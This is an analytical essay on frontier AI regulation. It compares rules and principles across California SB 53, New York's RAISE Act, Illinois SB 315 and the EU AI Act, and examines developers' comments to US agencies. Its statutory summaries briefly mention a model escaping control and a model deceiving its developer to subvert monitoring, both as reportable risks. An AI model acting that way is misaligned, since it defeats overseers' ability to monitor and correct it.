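# Why frontier AI developers favor broad principles over specific rules in regulation

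## Rules, principles and the AI laws in dispute

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws that place safety duties on these companies, and the White House has recommended a federal law that would override the state ones. Much of the dispute is over how detailed these laws should be. A legislature can require appropriate safeguards and let the company choose them, or it can specify the tests, controls and deadlines itself. Frontier developers have often asked for broad duties and objected to detailed ones. There is no simple answer to why they do so, or to whether broad duties help safety practice keep up with the technology or just make promises harder to enforce.

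Developers differ on regulation, and they change their minds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, which is about the strictest form of regulation. Yet the two least demanding of the nine frameworks were the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed in May 2024, and a transparency proposal by Anthropic. CSIS infers that companies prefer flexible frameworks that leave decisions with them, and adds that they do not necessarily want to do less about safety. The inference is plausible, but two documents are weak evidence of what an industry wants, and Anthropic wrote its proposal for legislators to adopt.

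A single law can also mix rules and principles. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident but lets it decide which safeguards to put in its safety plan. Saying that a company "favors principles" therefore means little unless the reader knows which requirement it was discussing and when.

A *rule* is a requirement that settles in advance what conduct complies, while a *principle* states an aim and leaves compliance to be judged later. *Specificity* is how much of what counts as compliance the law settles before the company acts. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle, and a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol as an example of a rule. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and say the right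 level of specificity can differ between requirements and change over time. For frontier AI, they would start nearer the principles end, under close oversight.

### General, vague, or up to the company

People on both sides of the dispute use "broad" for at least three different things.

General wording can cover many cases and still be clear. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This definition covers models of every design, from every company, and leaves few borderline cases.

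A rule on a narrow subject can still be vague about borderline cases. For example, a California developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the statute sets no numerical threshold for how much retraining is substantial.

Discretion concerns who gets to decide. SB 53 leaves the question about modified models to the developer, whose safety plan must explain how it determines when a model has changed enough. A clearer example is the summaries that developers must send the state about catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. California and New York word this requirement equally vaguely but give developers different amounts of discretion. In California the summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", according to the statutory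 text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so the company decides. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets a three-month default and allows a "reasonable" alternative, but the developer may only request one, and it must be "agreed upon by the office" that administers the law, which gives the regulator a veto.

This distinction helps explain companies' objections to detailed rules. A developer may be concerned about generality, because it fears the rule will miss new kinds of model, or about discretion, because it wants to make the decision itself. Vague wording does not always favor the company, since a vague duty can be more demanding than a precise one if a regulator has the power to interpret it.

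Lawmakers thus have to choose who fills in the detail of each requirement, as well as how specific to make it. Schuett and colleagues treat this as a separate question, and the enacted laws handle it in several ways. California's legislature set the 10²⁶ threshold itself, and a state department may only recommend changes to it each year. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The EU AI Act relies partly on standards bodies, and a company that meets a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. All three states leave the content of the safety plan to the developer, which regulation scholars call management-based regulation. A plainer name is a *self-written duty*, a legal duty to write one's own safety plan, publish it and follow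 it. The plan is usually called a *safety framework*.

A regulation can make a requirement more specific without any change in the statute. If New York's office adopts one next year, developers will have to follow a specific rule where they now have only a broad principle.

### One requirement at four levels

Model weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison include some duty to protect weights, so weight security is a convenient example of how the same aim can be stated more or less specifically.

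The least specific version of the requirement states only an aim. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not specify whether the protection must be adequate against a casual attempt by an employee or an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

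A duty that a developer writes for itself is a step more specific. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. How much this binds the developer depends on what it writes. Suppose one developer promises that two senior employees will approve every export of weights, and another promises "robust, industry-leading protections". Both have covered the topic, but only the first, more careful developer has given outsiders something definite to check.

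The next level is a named standard, where a law would order companies to meet a particular published standard that somebody else maintains. None of the four enacted regimes does this for model weights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closest. A company that signs the Code must describe how far its security measures align with international standards or "other relevant guidance", such as a report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organization. The Code does not require any particular degree of alignment.

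The most specific form is a fixed list of controls. Such a law might, for example, require encrypted storage, two-person approval for copying, a cap on the number of staff with access and an outside penetration test every six months. The Code partly takes this approach. An appendix lists security mitigations, and signatories must implement them or adopt alternatives that achieve the same objectives, justifying any alternatives in writing to the EU's AI Office.

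The Code therefore combines several levels of specificity. It starts with the general aim of Article 55, has each company define a "Security Goal" naming the kinds of attacker it means to withstand, refers to outside guidance, and adds a default list.

### What the enacted laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's model closely. Illinois came third with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

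The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. A *frontier developer* is one that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and a *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

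The table sets out the main terms, taken from the statutory texts.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | All general-purpose models; heavier duties for those with "systemic risk" |
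| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of internal-use risk | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | For systemic-risk models: evaluate, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
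| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

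All three state laws center on a framework that must cover the same ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. Developers must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, which apply only to large developers, but smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

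The laws differ in small ways. In California and Illinois, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while in New York it "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A court could read more or less into that difference than the drafters did. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, which SB 53 does not, according to the comparison in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's final penalties are much lower than those in the original bill, which allowed up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

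On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed an Illinois law that is the first in any state to require independent annual audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. CSIS discusses this duty together with third-party model evaluation, which legislators dropped from SB 53 and RAISE. But evaluators test the model, whereas the Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the statute's framework and transparency section, and how good its internal controls are.

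In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The 72-hour duty to report incidents also begins on January 1, 2027, because the statute sets no later date for it.

The EU regime reaches further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds its four duties for models with systemic risk, which is the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSIS notes that the EU's computing threshold is lower than the American ones, and that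 the EU can designate smaller models directly.

The Code of Practice sets out practical steps for complying with Article 55. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under the Code's own terms, signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

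Penalties also differ in scale. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines for intentional or negligent infringement, with a ceiling of €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require risk-mitigation measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

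### Precise on procedure, broad on substance

All four regimes specify exactly when a developer must report, publish, update or submit to audit, but they are much less exact about which safeguards are enough.

The EU Code has the sharpest contrast between specific rules and broad principles. A signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, provide its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and keep incident records for at least five years. It also must not release a model unless it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the company writes the criteria for acceptance. These must normally include measurable risk tiers, at least one of them above what the model has reached, and an "appropriate" safety margin. The glossary defines appropriate as "suitable and necessary to achieve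 the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An engineer could use that definition to rule out careless work, but not to decide when to stop.

The gap is wider in the states. SB 53's main penalty clause lists four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. New York has the same four, and Illinois adds failure to obtain an audit. Inadequate safeguards are not a ground in any of the three. A developer that follows a weak framework would arguably comply, provided the document covers the ten topics. In Europe, the Commission can judge whether protection is adequate and require more, so the broad wording there leaves some of the discretion with a regulator.

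Procedure and substance are not completely separate, because exact deadlines often depend on inexact triggers. The 72-hour clock in Illinois starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, but this counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone at the company has to judge whether it does before the deadline can be applied.

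How a rule defines an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. In all three states, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. If a foreign government stole a developer's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have no incident to report under the states' 15-day or 72-hour deadlines. Under the EU Code, the same theft would call for an initial report within five days.

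## What theory says about the choice, and what developers stand to gain

Lobbying aside, one reason the four regimes are more exact about deadlines than about safeguards is that a deadline is easier to write than a good safeguard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) builds an economic comparison on that difference, using "standard" to mean a principle. With a rule, a legislature or agency works out in advance what counts as compliance. With a principle, the company has to work that out when deciding how to act, and a regulator or court does so again afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write than principles but less to apply.

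Kaplow separates whether a law is a rule or a principle from how complicated it is. California's 10²⁶ threshold is a rule that takes one line to state, while a duty of reasonable care is a principle that can fill volumes once courts have applied it to enough disputes.

### When a rule is worth writing

Some invented figures illustrate the comparison. Suppose an agency wants developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. A rule that sets out the test protocol costs $10 million to write, because the agency has to commission studies first, and $0.1 million each time it is applied. A principle requiring "adequate testing" costs $1 million to write and $1 million each time it is applied, because scientists and lawyers have to argue in every case about what is adequate. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* million dollars and the principle 1 + *n*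 million. They break even at 10 cases, when each has cost $11 million, and the rule is cheaper after that.

If the science changes so fast that the agency must write the rule three times, while the principle can stay as it is, the rule costs 30 + 0.1*n* and the break-even point rises to about 32 cases. Each further rewrite adds about 11 cases.

The economic argument for principles in frontier AI is that a specific rule may not be used often enough to justify the work of writing it. A speed limit hardly ever changes and applies to millions of drivers, so the work of setting it is trivial for each journey. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and new capabilities or better tests may make a rule obsolete before it has settled many cases. Principles do better on *adaptability*, which is how quickly a requirement, or the practice under it, can change when capabilities, risks or safety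 methods change.

Even a few companies can produce many cases, however. If five developers each release four major models a year, an agency has 20 cases. On the same figures, the principle costs $21 million a year, while a rule costs $12 million if it lasts the whole year and $42 million if the agency has to rewrite it every quarter. So even with few developers, a rule can be worth writing if it stays valid long enough. An incident-reporting deadline might last for decades, but a protocol for testing dangerous capabilities might need replacing within months.

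These sums leave out the effect on conduct. Kaplow also argues that when people can look up a rule cheaply, they are more likely to follow it than a principle whose content a court will supply later. A rule might therefore prevent more harm even if it costs more in total.

The sums also combine costs that fall on different people. Taxpayers cover most of the cost of writing a rule, while a company pays its own lawyers to interpret a principle. If developers cared only about these legal costs, they ought to prefer rules. A developer that asks for principles must expect some other gain, such as cheaper or better safeguards, or more say over what the words mean.

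Precision has several parts, which can conflict. Scholars of administrative law in the 1980s distinguished transparency (the words have one accepted meaning), accessibility (people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (following them achieves the aim). For many years, US aviation regulators barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60. That rule was transparent and accessible but not very congruent, since it grounded healthy 61-year-olds and let some unfit 50-year-olds fly. A ban on pilots who "pose an unreasonable risk" would match the aim better, but pilots could not be sure whether it covered them. A formula combining a dozen medical scores might be transparent and congruent but too laborious to use.

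The computing threshold has the same weakness as the age limit. Schuett and colleagues note that computing power is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for its risk. An agency could answer a complaint that the threshold tracks risk poorly by writing a better rule, but that would not satisfy a developer that wants to make the decision itself.

### Principles under close oversight

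Schuett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI, one requirement at a time. They first set an upper limit on how specific the requirement should be, based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' incentives match the public interest. They then consider whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should supply the detail, based on who has the expertise and who can update the text quickly. They work through nine safety practices from a list the UK government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

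Schuett and colleagues concluded that requirements for most of the nine should stay fairly abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. They described model evaluation as more art than science. Elicitation, or drawing out abilities that a model has but does not readily show, was particularly difficult. If a law prescribed one year's elicitation techniques, developers could comply fully the next year and still miss a dangerous capability. But they thought lawmakers could already specify some things, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models.

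They recommend that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build the expertise to do this. As good practices emerge and regulators become more capable, the regime should rely more on rules.

They envision intrusive oversight. Regulators would have the power to investigate and correct practices that violate the principles. Before each deployment, regulators might require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside evaluators would test the models, and auditors would check whether companies follow their own policies. A developer that cites this advice to support flexible wording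 but opposes inspection follows only part of it. The three state laws also fall well short of the advice, since their main penalty clauses do not cover inadequate safeguards.

The advice rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if any of these is contested, but their reasoning does not support this for every assumption.

| Assumption | Which way the advice turns if it is false |
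|---|---|
| **A.** Frontier AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Toward rules, because a rule aimed at a stable, familiar risk is more likely to work |
| **B.** Many safety practices are still nascent | Toward rules, because lawmakers could prescribe practices with a good record |
| **C.** Developers are best placed to innovate on safety | Toward rules, because limiting developers' discretion would cost less if others could innovate as well |
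| **D.** Developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest | Away from rules and close oversight, because developers would tend to use their discretion well |
| **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and information | Toward rules, because regulators could write good ones |
| **F.** Regulators are better at assessing company practices than at setting detailed rules | Toward rules if regulators can write them just as well; if they can do neither, new wording will not help much until they gain expertise |
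| **G.** Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Toward rules, which tell companies more clearly where they stand |

Assumption D is the exception because it mainly supports oversight. Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push developers to spend too little on safety, especially if other people would bear much of the harm. They admit that this could favor either kind of requirement. Companies with poor incentives might interpret a principle to suit themselves, which favors rules, but they might also exploit gaps in a rule, which favors principles. They would need oversight in either case.

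Assumption C depends partly on policy. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. They also credit OpenAI with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. But a law could require developers to give outside researchers more access, which would weaken the case for leaving safety methods to the companies.

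The advice probably depends most on F. A regulator can usually judge a safety plan more easily than write one, but it still needs technical staff and the developer's data. Without them, it would have to take the developer's word that the safeguards are adequate, and the legal duty would be little different from a voluntary promise.

Starting from principles and tightening them later is also politically difficult. By the time regulators are ready to write rules, developers will have built their procedures around the flexible regime, and some will resist the change. US nuclear regulation moved from detailed rules toward principles, so regulation does not have to start with principles.

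### Why a developer might want principles

A developer could want principles for reasons that also serve the public. It may know more than the regulator about which safety methods work. If its own test for dangerous capabilities is better than the official one, a rule that makes it run the official test wastes money and may displace the better test. Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking, where staff do only what is on the list. Some companies go further and design their products to get around the rules. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars used software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

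Other reasons are more self-interested. The simplest is that a principle lets the developer choose the cheapest method it can defend. This need not harm anyone, since a cheaper method may work just as well. The danger is that the regulator usually knows less than the developer about what a safeguard would cost, so it has trouble telling whether a safeguard is impractical or the developer just does not want it.

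A principle can also give the developer control over interpretation. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), which draws mainly on British financial regulation, explains how this affects inspections. An inspector can measure a fire door if a rule specifies its size, but if the law requires "a safe system of work", the inspector has to persuade the company that the official reading is right, and the company can dispute it. When a developer writes its own duty, it is also the first to interpret it, and it may have followed its own reading for years before anyone challenges it.

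That control depends on the regulator being weak or cautious. Black describes a case in which Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. They had broken no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen the strategy, so a detailed rulebook would have protected Citigroup better. But the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, relied only on two broad principles about due care and proper risk management to fine the bank £4 million and make it surrender nearly £10 million in profits.

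A developer's last reason for wanting principles is that outsiders may find it harder to prove a breach.

### The chance of a proven breach

*Enforceability* is how readily an outsider with legal power can detect a breach, prove it and impose a consequence that matters. The standard economic model combines these steps in one condition. If a company cares only about money, the law deters a breach when

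*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by skipping a round of safety testing and releasing its model sooner, and the penalty is $20 million. The law deters the breach only if the chance of a sanction is above 25%. Suppose also that the regulator discovers half of all breaches. Under a rule that requires a specific testing protocol, it can prove 80% of the breaches it discovers, so the chance of a sanction is 40%, the expected penalty is $8 million, and the developer runs the tests. Under a principle that requires "adequate" testing, both sides hire experts and the regulator can prove only 20% of the breaches it discovers. The chance of a sanction falls to 10% and the expected penalty to $2 million, so the developer skips the tests.

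In this invented case, inspection alone would not solve the problem. Even if the regulator discovered every breach, *p* would rise only to 20% and the expected penalty to $4 million. The legislature would also have to raise the penalty or make breaches easier to prove, for example by giving the regulator power to define "adequate".

Even a regulator that can prove a breach may not punish it. Black notes that regulators can be wary of punishing a breach of a principle when they have not criticized the conduct before, because firms will call the penalty retrospective. A regulator with little political support may prefer to avoid the dispute.

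The wording matters much less when penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter a single $5 million breach even if a sanction were certain, so the developer in this example would gain little by making that law vaguer. It would have more reason to care about the wording if a proven violation also led to lawsuits, lost government contracts or bad publicity, all of which add to *F*. This is a reason to doubt that fear of fines alone explains much of the lobbying over the state laws.

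The condition also assumes that the company treats breaking the law as a business decision. Managers may refuse to do so, and they have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. But Black found leading consultancies advising financial firms to weigh the cost of compliance against the risk of non-compliance, including enforcement action and reputational damage. Black worries that principles could encourage this habit. Principles are supposed to make firms think about what is right, but they also make firms guess what a regulator will accept. A firm that treats those guesses as risks to manage may start asking whether it can get away with something.

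### Why a developer might want rules instead

Vague duties can also make companies more cautious. A developer gains no further legal protection by doing more than a precise rule requires, but under a principle, each extra precaution makes it less likely that a court will find a breach. If the penalties are large, a developer may take precautions that nobody intended to require.

In *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008), the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz takes this reasoning further. He argues that people facing unpredictable liability tend to adopt the most conservative interpretation of a principle, especially if they are rich enough to be worth suing. They end up behaving as if a strict rule bound them, unless the law protects good-faith judgments. Frontier developers are rich enough to be worth suing, so they might well ask for rules to know when they have done enough.

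Black makes a similar prediction and ties it to enforcement. Firms governed by a principle face what Black calls interpretive risk, the chance that the regulator will disagree with their reading. They try to reduce it by asking for more specific rules. If the regulator punishes every infraction, firms demand clear boundaries so strongly that the principles turn into detailed rules. A developer's preference for broad wording may therefore depend on who will enforce it.

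Firms may also want a *safe harbor*, a provision that treats a company as compliant, or shields it from liability, if it meets stated conditions. The FSA offered something close to this, though not formally a safe harbor. It would "confirm" guidance written by an industry body, and a firm that followed the guidance could rely on it for protection against enforcement. The FSA also promised not to hold departures from the guidance against a firm. This combination appeals to companies because a broad duty leaves them free to choose their methods and precise, optional guidance protects them if they follow it. A developer can consistently ask for both, so its support for technical standards does not show that it wants binding rules.

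These tensions are among seven paradoxes in Black's paper, and several of the others could affect AI companies. Broad words often acquire narrow, unwritten meanings. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not say what proportion of its shares a company had to offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%, which regular participants knew and a newcomer might not. Simple language can also fail to communicate. The FSA explained its principles in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each one for hints of a change. Firms often respond by hiring the same few consultants, so their supposedly flexible systems end up similar.

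Principles also give a firm's compliance department more responsibility, which helps a strong department and overloads a weak one. Black's final paradox is that principles can help regulators and firms trust each other, but work only if they already trust each other a good deal. Black adds that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems, since a firm can also treat a detailed rule as a risk to manage, and regulators can enforce it weakly.

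The last motive for wanting rules is to burden rivals. An annual audit or a permanent security team is harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, so an established developer could gain from a demanding rule that applies to everyone. Vague duties can also burden small companies more. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle uncertainty because they are large. A small competitor has less money for lawyers and fewer contacts who know how officials interpret the law. A wish to burden rivals therefore does not clearly predict which kind of wording a developer will prefer. It would show more clearly in the developer's position on exemptions for small companies, such as the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

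### What each motive predicts

A developer's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, because a company trying to avoid penalties would also say it wanted to protect safety and innovation. Its detailed requests are better evidence, because different motives lead to different positions on audits, definitions, regulators' powers and exemptions, even when they lead to the same general praise of flexibility.

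| Motive | What the developer's documents should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of safety methods | Specific faults in a proposed test or safeguard, and a better alternative | The same objections to simple deadlines, where technical knowledge matters little |
| Avoiding box-ticking | Support for judging results, with outside experts doing the judging | A request that completed paperwork should count as compliance |
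| Lower cost | Opposition to expensive duties however they are worded, and acceptance of cheap, precise ones | Support for a costly rule that also binds the developer itself |
| Control over interpretation | Requests to let the developer define key terms, and opposition to giving a regulator that power | Acceptance of a regulator's veto or power to write rules |
| A smaller chance of proven breach | Opposition to audits, inspections, lawsuits and precise published promises | Support for independent audits with access to internal records |
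| Certainty | Requests for definitions, numerical thresholds and official guidance | A preference for undefined terms after a regulator has offered to define them |
| A safe harbor | Support for detailed standards if following them protects the company | Support for the same standards as a binding minimum, with no protection attached |
| Burdening rivals | Support for costly duties on smaller developers, and opposition to size thresholds | Support for exempting smaller developers |

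A developer that opposes mandatory audits may want to save money, hide breaches or avoid auditors who don't understand its models. Its response to a compromise would be better evidence of its motive than its opposition alone. If it still objects after a legislator offers to pay for the audits and let it help choose qualified auditors, cost and the auditors' competence are less likely to be its real concerns.

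Changes in enforcement offer another test. If Black is right about interpretive risk, developers should ask for more precise wording when a bill adds large penalties or allows private lawsuits, even if the duties stay the same. A developer concerned only with choosing the best safety methods would have less reason to change its view of the wording.

These motives should also become easier to tell apart over time. A developer that wants principles because safety methods are immature should accept more rules as the methods improve and regulators learn to assess them, while one that wants to keep control over interpretation would still object.

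## What developers tell government agencies in public comments

Public comments are a good place to find those detailed requests, because a developer has to put in writing what it wants from a particular agency. A US agency planning a regulation normally publishes the proposed text, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version. A *request for information* usually comes earlier. The agency asks open questions instead of proposing text, and commenters can choose what to discuss.

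The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made the largest recent request for comments on AI. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) asked companies, universities, state governments and anyone else to suggest priorities for an AI Action Plan by March 15, 2025. The government received 10,068 relevant responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that collected them. The plan's stated aims included keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, which gave companies a reason to list the requirements they found burdensome.

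A company's public comment is good evidence of what it is willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence of what it would tell a different government. A month before the developers submitted their comments, Vice President JD Vance had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that they seemed to heed him. The newsletter counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. The word actually appears at least three times in OpenAI's, but none of those uses concerns a duty on developers. Anthropic presented its concerns about dangerous models as matters of national security. Vocabulary therefore reveals little about the companies' motives, and their specific requests are better evidence.

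### Standards instead of detailed laws

Google made the most direct case against writing detail into law. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) argues that technical standards may often be better than "specific terms or thresholds in law or policy" because standards keep up with the technology more easily. Google wanted regulation to focus on particular uses of AI, build on existing rules for each sector and intervene directly only where a need had been demonstrated. The trade association TechNet (2025) likewise asked for a "risk-based, sector-specific" approach that relied on existing laws.

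OpenAI took a similar position that autumn, when OSTP asked which federal regulations were holding AI back. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group that also responded, dates that request to September 26. In OpenAI's reply of October 27, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked that any new federal AI regulation be "flexible and performance-based", focusing on objectives without over-specifying designs. Lehane listed five mechanisms for achieving this:

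- references to consensus standards that change over time
- safe harbors for companies that comply with recognized standards
- assessment by accredited bodies in place of "prescriptive checklists"
- pilot projects to test methods before they become law
- periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a requirement expire unless lawmakers renew it

A performance-based requirement can be precise about results. A law could require that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get weapon-making instructions from a model succeed, and let the developer decide how to achieve that. Lehane did not propose such a limit or say who should set one, so the request is compatible with either a demanding rule or a very loose principle.

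Consensus standards can be extremely detailed, so a company that asks for them in place of statutory thresholds may be asking for just as much detail, written by a standards body instead of a legislature. Companies usually have more influence over standards bodies, because their engineers sit on the committees that write the standards. A standard also stays voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. Google wanted "market-driven" standards, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, continuing its work on them. But it also wanted the US and its allies to align on risk thresholds for frontier models, so it apparently objected only to putting thresholds in statutes.

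The argument that standards adapt faster is reasonable, but neither company gave much evidence for it. Google names no outdated threshold, and its example concerns privacy technology. Lehane offers five mechanisms but no example of a federal AI rule that had become outdated. Such detail may not belong in a response to a broad request for priorities. Still, the companies' better knowledge of safety methods would be a more convincing explanation for their preference if they had identified a faulty test and described a better one.

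Lehane wrote that national standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and that federal regulation should not outpace them. Schuett and colleagues also thought detailed rules should wait for better safety practices, but they wanted regulators to supervise developers closely in the meantime. Under Lehane's proposal, a slow standards process would delay regulation with no similar supervision to fill the gap. Sunset clauses remove obsolete requirements, but if Congress is deadlocked, they also remove good ones and leave a similar gap.

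### How much enforcement they would accept

In OpenAI's March 13, 2025 response to the Action Plan request, Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a partnership with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The response did not propose any binding federal safety duty. The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would receive an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and *preemption*, meaning that federal law would displace state regulations on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such regulation.

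This plan would remove state penalties from *F* in the deterrence condition, *p* × *F* > *G*, for any company that joined. No federal fine would replace them, and a company that left would mainly lose the benefits of membership. The same submission quotes a more demanding principle from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. A voluntary partnership would do little to hold them accountable.

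By October, Lehane was urging the administration to work with Congress on preempting state laws on frontier model security and safety for companies that voluntarily partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, and it succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. Under this proposal, states could still pilot policies on subjects such as child safety and AI literacy. Lehane also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data that companies gave CAISI from freedom-of-information requests. This could encourage developers to share more with the government, but journalists and researchers would have less information for checking developers' public claims.

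In the October letter, OpenAI accepts some outside checking through accredited conformity assessment, in which an officially recognized independent body examines whether a product or company meets a standard. This counts against the theory that OpenAI simply wanted to make breaches hard to prove, but how strongly depends on the standard. If the standard only requires a company to have a documented process for managing risk, an assessor can certify the paperwork without judging whether the model is safe.

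Google was more concerned about liability. It argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. It supported government evaluation of dangerous capabilities through "voluntary technical evaluations". It also proposed that developers be tested with their home government and that other countries accept the results, under the slogan "test once, run everywhere". This would avoid duplicate tests, but it could also let an American developer enter foreign markets based on tests that the US government had never required.

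Google's blog summary of the submission mentions preemption and technical standards but leaves out the request about misuse, which might be the request that matters most in a lawsuit.

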